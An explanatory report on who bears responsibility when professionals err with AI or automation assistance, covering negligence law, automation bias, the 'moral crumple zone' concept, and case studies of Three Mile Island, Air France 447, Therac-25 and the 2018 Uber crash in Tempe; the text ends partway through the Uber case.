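# Who answers for AI-assisted errors: professionals and the moral crumple zone

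## Who answers for a decision made with AI: the basic terms

Doctors, lawyers, judges and auditors increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions, and some of those decisions are wrong. It is hard to say who should answer for them, because the professional who makes the final call did not build the system, often did not choose it, and may be unable to see how it reached its conclusion. Much of the current argument concerns medicine. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association now use AI professionally, up from 38 percent in 2023.

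Suppose a hospital radiologist reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with an AI tool. The tool marks one image as normal. The radiologist looks at it, agrees, and signs the report. But the image shows an early tumor, and the patient loses a year of treatment.

At least five parties shaped that outcome, though only the radiologist's name is on the report. The developer chose the images the model learned from and decided how easily a user could overrule the model. A regulator allowed the tool onto the market. Someone at the hospital picked this product, a manager decided how many images the radiologist had to read in a shift, and the radiologist read this one. In the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), Price, Gerke and Cohen also include insurers, who decide whether to pay for such a tool and whether to cover the doctors who use it.

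### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Calling someone "responsible" for the missed tumor can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these meanings with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The broadest is causation. In their account, a person causes an outcome if their conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to bring it about, even if it was not the main or last cause. If a better-trained model or a lighter shift would have revealed the tumor, then the developer and the manager, as well as the radiologist, caused the delay.

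A person who helped cause an error deserves blame only if they could, in practice, have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. By these conditions, a radiologist who missed a tumor after barely glancing at the image deserves blame, but one who studied the image properly and missed a tumor that most colleagues would also have missed does not, though both played the same causal part. Porter and colleagues argue that the AI tool cannot deserve blame because it is not a moral agent, and it cannot owe damages because no legal system treats it as a person. Any blame or liability for what the tool contributed must therefore fall on people or institutions.

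Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the source of this definition, describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a superior or a professional body, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The consequences only have to be possible, so a radiologist who must explain a reading to a hospital review committee is accountable even if the committee decides that the reading was sound. The engineer who chose the AI's training images will probably never have to explain that choice to the committee.

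Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. It can fall on someone who deserves no blame, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that it can even fall on someone who did not contribute to the harm. The hospital may owe the patient damages for the radiologist's mistake even though nobody in its management saw the image.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues over a medical error usually claims negligence. The claim has four elements (duty, breach, causation and injury), and in the United States the patient must show that each is more likely than not. The radiologist must have owed the patient a duty of care, which is seldom disputed between doctor and patient, and must have breached it. The breach must have caused the harm, which means that a correct report would have led to earlier treatment and that earlier treatment would have made a difference.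 The patient must also have suffered an actual injury, so a careless reading of a healthy breast does not support a claim. Causation is often hard to prove in medicine because outcomes are matters of probability, and Price and colleagues expect that models that are hard to interpret will make it harder.

A professional is in breach if they fall short of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would do in the same circumstances. For doctors, US courts have long based this standard mainly on custom, or what competent doctors in the same specialty actually do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the law influence many courts, moved away from strict reliance on custom. Its new standard, as given in epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), is the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers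 in the same or similar circumstances", and juries may override customary practice. States can choose whether to adopt the change, and Aaron, Robertson and King warn physicians in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

AI unsettles this standard because practice is changing. If most radiologists come to use a tool that catches tumors well, a court may start to ask why the defendant didn't use it, or ignored it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes this as an emerging argument. Price and colleagues expect the standard to shift at different speeds in different specialties. They note that courts can slow the shift because they typically protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even when that practice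 is outdated. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that in November 2026 experts still saw few precedents for AI and malpractice in a field like radiology.

Who applies the standard varies by country. In the United States, lay jurors commonly decide which side's hired medical experts to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compare the two systems because a layperson's idea of what a careful doctor does with a machine's advice may not match a doctor's. Most US cases never reach a jury, because the parties settle or a judge decides the case as a question of law. Still, lawyers presumably settle based partly on a guess about what a jury would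 do.

### Who pays and who loses a license

Someone other than the negligent person often pays the damages. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a patient harmed by a hospital employee's negligence can collect from the hospital. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which complicates the claim, but a patient may still be able to hold the hospital liable by showing that it presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

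Vicarious liability makes the employer pay for a clinician's negligence, but the fault remains the clinician's. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, stress that a court must find the clinician negligent before the employer owes anything. If the radiologist did nothing wrong, the hospital is not vicariously liable, however poorly it chose its software. The patient would then need a claim against the hospital for its own conduct. Price and colleagues suggest that, because hospitals have a duty to check the competence of the doctors they take on, a patient might argue that they have a similar duty to check an AI system. When they wrote, Price and colleagues had found no reported decision on such facts.

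Product liability applies to the maker and is strict, so a seller can be liable for a defective product even after taking all possible care. US law recognizes defects in design, in the manufacture of a particular item, and in instructions or warnings. A mammography model trained almost entirely on one group of patients might have a defective design, and a label that doesn't mention that limit might be a defective warning. But most US courts have hesitated to apply these rules to healthcare software, which they have tended to see as a service that offers recommendations to a doctor, who then decides. The radiologist's signature therefore makes it easy to sue the radiologist and hard to sue the developer. Suing the developer is also expensive, because the patient's lawyers need experts to find and prove a defect inside an opaque model, while an ordinary negligence claim needs less evidence.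 Lawton and colleagues, writing about English law, call the doctor at the end of the chain a "softer target".

Bovens lists disciplinary measures separately from civil remedies and criminal penalties, and treats professional associations as a different forum from the courts. A medical board can reprimand a radiologist or suspend their license, but neither compensates the patient. Discipline may still be a worse threat to the professional than damages, because an employer or insurer can pay damages but can't serve a suspension for them.

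### The human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, monitor or be able to correct an automated system's output, such as the radiologist who accepts or rejects the tool's mark. Health authorities have built this arrangement into their rules. National Health Service guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and Japan's health ministry said in 2018 that AI is a "tool" and that the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. Developers also have a reason to like the arrangement. Lawton and colleagues note that a system sold as support for a clinician gets to market faster and more cheaply than one sold as a diagnostic. The arrangement rests on the assumption that people are good at checking machines. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" but cautions that this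 assumption does not always hold. When a system is rarely wrong, the person watching it grows less alert and misses the few errors it makes. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, summarized by Physicians Practice (2026), found that pairing a person with AI improved results only where the person was already better than the AI, and that human review worsened the AI's results where the AI was better.

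Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience reduced the drop, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

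Those figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic, since the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice on nearly a third of the later images. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, found a much smaller effect. Accuracy dropped by 4.8 percentage points after wrong feedback (9.6 among students) and rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may explain part of the difference. According to AHRQ, automation bias is strongest under time pressure and high workload, so the manager who set the length of the reading list may also have contributed to the missed tumor.

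### Blame and self-protection

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the term "moral crumple zone" to name the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A case fits the term if the person had little real power to prevent the harm but bears most of the blame, while others who had more control bear less.

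Elish wrote about how the public sees an accident. Lawton and colleagues use "liability sink" for the legal counterpart, a clinician who absorbs liability for advice that he or she had no part in shaping. Public perception and the law may well both hold the clinician responsible. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) cites research in which people consistently hold physicians most liable when AI has contributed to a bad outcome, ahead of hospitals, AI vendors and regulators.

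Professionals who expect this have a reason to protect themselves. Defensive compliance means following a machine's advice against one's own judgment because being wrong after overruling it would have worse consequences for the professional. Suppose the radiologist does suspect a tumor but leaves it out of the report because the tool marked the image as normal. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) uses a similar case, in which a physician retracts a finding to match the AI, to examine the law in Japan. Defensive override means rejecting advice one thinks is sound because being wrong after following it would be worse for the professional. In this case, the radiologist thinks the tool is probably right that the breast is healthy but calls the patient back for a biopsy anyway, because "I trusted the software" would sound bad in court. Which one a professional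 leans toward should depend on which mistake the people judging the case would punish more harshly, and researchers have begun to test that with mock jurors.

Automation bias and defensive compliance can leave the same record, a signed report that repeats the AI tool's error. A radiologist with automation bias believes the tool, while one practicing defensive compliance doubts it but follows it for fear of a lawsuit. Training or a better display might help a radiologist who trusts the tool too much, but neither does much for one who already distrusts it.

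Cases of AI-assisted error differ mainly in how much the professional could have done to prevent the error. In many collisions involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the software gave up control less than one second before the first impact, Lawton and colleagues report. That is too late for a driver to take over safely. A lawyer who files a brief with a citation invented by a chatbot could have looked the case up in a few minutes. The radiologist is somewhere in between, because the tumor is visible on the image, but the tool has indicated that nothing is wrong and there are many more scans to read before the shift ends. This difference largely determines whether the blame is fair and whether making someone else liable would prevent the next error.

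## Three Mile Island and Air France 447: the origin of the idea

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. AI played no part in either accident. She and Tim Hwang had already studied the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots when she posted a first version of the paper online in April 2016. Official investigators examined both accidents in detail, so her account of who had control can be compared with theirs.

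### Three Mile Island, 1979

The plant's second reactor had been operating commercially for three months. Water in a closed primary loop carried heat from the core to a separate secondary loop, which produced steam for a turbine. If the primary water stopped carrying heat away, the core would melt.

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of secondary water. As Elish tells it, the reactor and turbine shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started within seconds. But the water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it jammed open, and the cooling water began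 to drain away.

The operators did not know about the leak. According to *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. No instrument showed them directly how much cooling water was left. They judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop. But when a valve at the top of that tank sticks open, the level can rise even while the reactor is losing water.

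An emergency system had automatically begun to pump in water at 1,000 gallons per minute. The operators thought there was already too much water and cut the flow to less than 100. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Instead, much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and more than a third of it melted. The building contained most of the radiation, and the commission expected a negligible effect on physical health.

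The control room made the mistake more likely. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

Other operators had made the same mistake before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, so nothing serious happened. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo, 13 months before Three Mile Island, that the same error could cause a very serious accident and that operators needed clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the danger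 in January 1978. Neither the supplier nor the NRC passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants. One of the Three Mile Island operators had also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company did nothing.

Little of this made the headlines. Less than two weeks after the accident, the front page of the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press covered an NRC report under the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

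Elish finds the same emphasis in the report of the President's Commission, usually called the Kemeny commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. She quotes its statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. But she leaves out the next sentence, in which the commissioners report problems with the operators, the plant's management and the NRC. Just before the quoted passage, they explain that by "people-related" problems they mean the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. They agree that the operators turned a small incident into a serious accident, but conclude that with so many other deficiencies an accident like this was "eventually inevitable".

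That distinction was easy to miss. Physics Today ran the headline *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Newspaper coverage therefore supports Elish's reading of Three Mile Island better than the commission's report does.

### Air France 447, 2009

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which is "fly-by-wire", meaning that the pilot moves a small side-stick and computers move the control surfaces in response. Under Normal Law, the usual control rules, the computers block any command that would make the aircraft stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to Alternate Law, which removes this protection and leaves only a warning.

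According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the captain of Air France 447 left the cockpit to rest at about 2 a.m., and two co-pilots took over. Ten minutes later the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, gave inconsistent readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, the controls switched to Alternate Law, and the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up.

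His colleague noticed that they had lost their speed readings and asked him several times to descend. The aircraft went on climbing, from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, and slowed down. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set the engines to take-off thrust and kept pulling back. By then the original fault had almost cleared. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds in all, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most.

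The cockpit's design made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. The two side-sticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. At one point the second co-pilot took control and the first took it back almost immediately, without either announcing it. Elish describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled back, each unaware of the other.

The stall warning was also misleading. To prevent false alarms, the system ignores its angle sensors when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. As the stall deepened, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right way to correct the stall, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back.

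The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. It hit the ocean about four minutes and twenty seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

The BEA listed the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognize the stall among the causes of the crash. It also found that the cockpit display had shown no clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and that neither co-pilot had any high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the first aircraft got its new probes on May 30, two days before the crash. The European regulator knew about the icing but had chosen not to make the replacement mandatory. According to Elish, American news outlets led with the pilots.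 One CNN story she quotes mentions the known problem with the probes only in its second half.

### How blame settles on the operator

Elish starts from the claim that control over systems like these is spread among many people, most of whom are elsewhere when the system fails. At Three Mile Island, they included the control room's designers, the regulators, and the managers who knew about the clogging pipe but kept the reactor running for weeks. The engineers who designed Flight 447's plane had decided years earlier when its computers would hand control to the pilots and when the stall warning would sound.

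Her next premise is that formal responsibility has not spread along with control. Under US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft and the "final authority" over it. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld it. Because Air France 447 was a French flight, the American rule illustrates a general approach but does not establish who was legally responsible for the crash.

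Regulators certify an autopilot as a closed system that does not have to work under every condition. It may hand control to the pilot when it reaches its limits, and it has functioned correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Suppose an autopilot loses its speed data, sounds an alarm and disconnects, and the pilot then loses control of the aircraft. The autopilot did everything its certificate requires, so on paper it did not fail. The handover may have gone badly, but the certificate covers only the software, not the combination of software and pilot, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

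Researchers have known for decades that people are bad at taking over in an emergency. People who watch a reliable system become less alert, and pilots who rarely fly by hand also lose manual skill. Elish points out a contradiction in giving pilots this job. Engineers, managers and regulators treat the automation as safer than the pilot until something goes wrong, then treat the pilot as the safer of the two. An NRC director told the Kemeny commission that people in his field had similarly assumed that reactor operators were "a force for good" who could only improve matters.

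Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see the same weakness in how developers test AI. (AUC is a common measure of model performance.) They argue that a benchmark score describes one component, while past disasters show that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. By this logic, a hospital could buy a model that tests very well and give it to radiologists who have too many scans to read, and the radiologists and model together could still miss tumors.

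Elish's last premise is that the press and official reports present the technology as sound. In 1986 a newspaper article about the Airbus A320, an earlier fly-by-wire model, quoted an expert who said the plane would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After a crash, someone who believes this will naturally assume that the plane was sound and the pilot got around its protections. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist said that Three Mile Island "would have saved itself" if the operators had not shut off the pumps. The Kemeny commission agreed that leaving the pumps on would have prevented the damage, but it also asked why the operators had turned them down.

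If these premises hold, the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish's metaphor therefore reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which is to protect the person inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system by letting blame fall on the nearest person.

Certification narrows what counts as a malfunction, but investigators can still criticize a certified design. The BEA did so with the A330, faulting the cockpit display and the design of the stall warning.

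### Why nobody blamed the Therac-25 technicians

Elish tests her idea against the contrasting case of the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while the screen showed an error that implied it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. The technicians had made a mistake too, but the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake".

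One explanation is that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone knows much about the causes. This fits Three Mile Island well, but it fits Flight 447 less well because the CNN story she quotes appeared in July 2012, after the BEA had finished a three-year investigation.

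What operators could see may also explain who gets blamed. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a problem except their patients' pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to correct it. In Elish's view, the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react, but the system they worked in had made it hard for them to use it. Blame seems to fall on people who appear to have had a good chance of preventing the harm but really had a small one, while those who never had a chance are easy to excuse.

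Elish also argues that the Therac-25 failed to do what its makers intended, while the reactor and the airliner performed as designed. This contrast is less clear than she suggests, since a valve jammed at Three Mile Island and the probes iced over on Flight 447. It holds better for the parts that gave operators information. The indicator light and the stall warning both worked as designed but misled the operators.

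The three conditions given earlier (most of the blame, little real power, and less blame for others with more control) are a working interpretation of Elish's text, since she gives no formula. This report uses them to test the cases that follow. The Therac-25 technicians don't meet the first condition. The Three Mile Island operators meet all three in newspaper coverage, but it is doubtful that they meet the third in the Kemeny report, which mainly concluded that the NRC and the nuclear industry had to change fundamentally.

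### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and many hands

Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. People usually choose a scapegoat to protect someone else, and the scapegoat may have had nothing to do with the harm. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the rules, the certificate and the news coverage all point to the person at the controls. Replacing a dishonest manager might end scapegoating but would leave this arrangement in place.

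The idea also differs from a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied in 2004 to machines that learn. He argued that if nobody could have predicted or controlled what such a machine did, nobody can fairly be blamed for it. In a moral crumple zone, some people who could fairly be blamed largely escape blame. At Three Mile Island, the engineer's memo shows that the reactor's supplier knew about the danger and could have warned the plant. The two problems can still be connected, because Elish thinks that operators tend to get the blame when it is unclear who is accountable.

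In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the related problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to identify the individuals responsible for a failure. She used the Therac-25 as an example, since its programmers and executives had all played a part. The problem of many hands explains why the people who built a system are hard to blame, and Elish's concept describes where the blame goes instead.

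Sometimes taking the blame is part of the operator's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop can play, one of which is to take on liability and censure. The others are to correct the system's errors, act as a backup when it breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, slow the process down, connect the system with its users, stand in for human values, and preserve a human job.

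These roles need different working conditions. A person needs time, good information and the authority to overrule the machine to correct its errors, but can absorb liability with little more than a signature. If a law or hospital policy requires a human in the loop without saying what the person is for, that person can therefore end up taking the blame for errors they had no way to prevent.

### The operators did make mistakes

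The obvious objection to Elish is that the people in her two cases did cause the harm, which leaves it unclear what her concept adds. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the pumps that would have saved the reactor, and on Air France 447, a pilot pulled back on his stick while a voice repeated the word "stall". Elish grants that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

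It adds a reason to look at what made the mistake likely. One way is to ask whether other trained people had made the same mistake in the same position, and in both cases they had. The Davis-Besse operators had interfered with their emergency pumps, and the BEA found that crews before Flight 447 had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, without anyone noticing the pattern and correcting it. One crew's error may be due to carelessness, but if several crews make the same error, the next one probably will too, however harshly anyone punishes the last. The people who can change the display, the training or the instructions then have more power to prevent the next accident than the operator does.

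But the record of other crews also counts against the pilots of Flight 447. Air France crews had run into iced probes repeatedly in 2008 and 2009, and none of those flights ended in disaster. The BEA also concluded that the corrections the second co-pilot called out, though imprecise, were enough to manage the situation in the short term. Flight 447 is the weaker example on that part of the test, because its pilots seem to have had more real power to prevent the harm than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them from the start.

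French courts have spent years on the same question. Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but another court sent it to trial. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) reversed the acquittals, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum.

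*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's summary of the faults, covers much of what Elish accuses the press of neglecting. Airbus had not provided a display message explaining the failure in its first seconds. It had underrated the danger of iced probes, so the aircraft stayed in service, and it had been slow to inform the airlines. It had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure, although experts believed the aircraft could still be recovered at 35,000 feet. Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had not learned from their earlier incidents. The court held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and it rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

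The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as DW reported in *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The ruling goes further than Elish, who treats control as shared. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the conviction. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the prosecutors' submissions as well as the earlier dismissal and acquittal.

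Elish wrote about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and expressly not about legal liability, so the conviction does not refute her. She did suggest that news stories and accident reports can bring those perceptions into the law, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. In the Air France case, an appeal court held the companies responsible almost seventeen years after the crash. The pilots had died in it, so no prosecutor could charge them, whereas the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, which Elish also discusses, survived.

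## The Uber crash in Tempe: the safety driver and the company

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's own driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo SUV. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over if the software failed.

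### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away.

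To avoid Herzberg, the software had to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions, but whenever it changed the classification, it discarded those positions. It treated objects of unknown type as stationary. Uber's engineers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
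|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
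| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Police later found that on that road the car could brake about 30 percent harder than Uber's limit. The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the driver got no audible alert when it began.

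After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. Braking within Uber's limit could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

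The Volvo had come from the factory with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

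### One driver instead of two

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez began her training as the second employee and switched to working alone that October. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

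The second employee could have spotted a hazard that the driver missed. The NTSB also thought this person could remind the driver of her responsibilities, and Vasquez would presumably have found it harder to ignore the road with a colleague beside her.

Uber had a camera pointed at each driver but seldom reviewed the video. It banned phone use at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule, retrained nine of them and fired the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

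### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez's account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip, from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. Camera footage shows she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put a phone before setting off. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

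She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers gave a different account at her sentencing in 2023. They said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, some of the distraction came from her job, but the NTSB concluded that it came from her personal phone.

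A driver watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time. The streetlights were adequate and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving unit: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of alertness that comes with watching a reliable system. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture.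 The other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

Of the NTSB report's 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's system or management and two concern Vasquez's inattention. One of these describes her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, used the same term for both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez had made the trip 73 times without a crash, and Uber had dropped the second employee because testing was going well.

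The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. But a ranked list of causes is easy to read as a ranking of blame. LAist's summary of the findings called Vasquez's failure the "main cause", although it also listed the other factors. People read the Kemeny commission's report on Three Mile Island in much the same way.

### Uber settles and Vasquez pleads guilty

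Attention had turned to Vasquez long before the NTSB finished its investigation. According to Elish, television stations and websites repeatedly played two clips from the car, one of the road and one of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she had not ruled out charges against Vasquez.

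Herzberg's family settled with Uber less than two weeks after the crash, 12News reported. The settlement spared the company a trial that might have set a precedent on liability for self-driving cars, as Fortune (2018) pointed out.

The criminal case went first to the Maricopa County Attorney, who passed it to Yavapai County because the Maricopa office had worked with Uber before. On March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back for further review and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

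Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to CKOM. The county attorney, Allister Adel, said anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for controlling the vehicle safely. That is the usual rule for drivers, but Vasquez's employer had hired her to sit in a car that drove itself.

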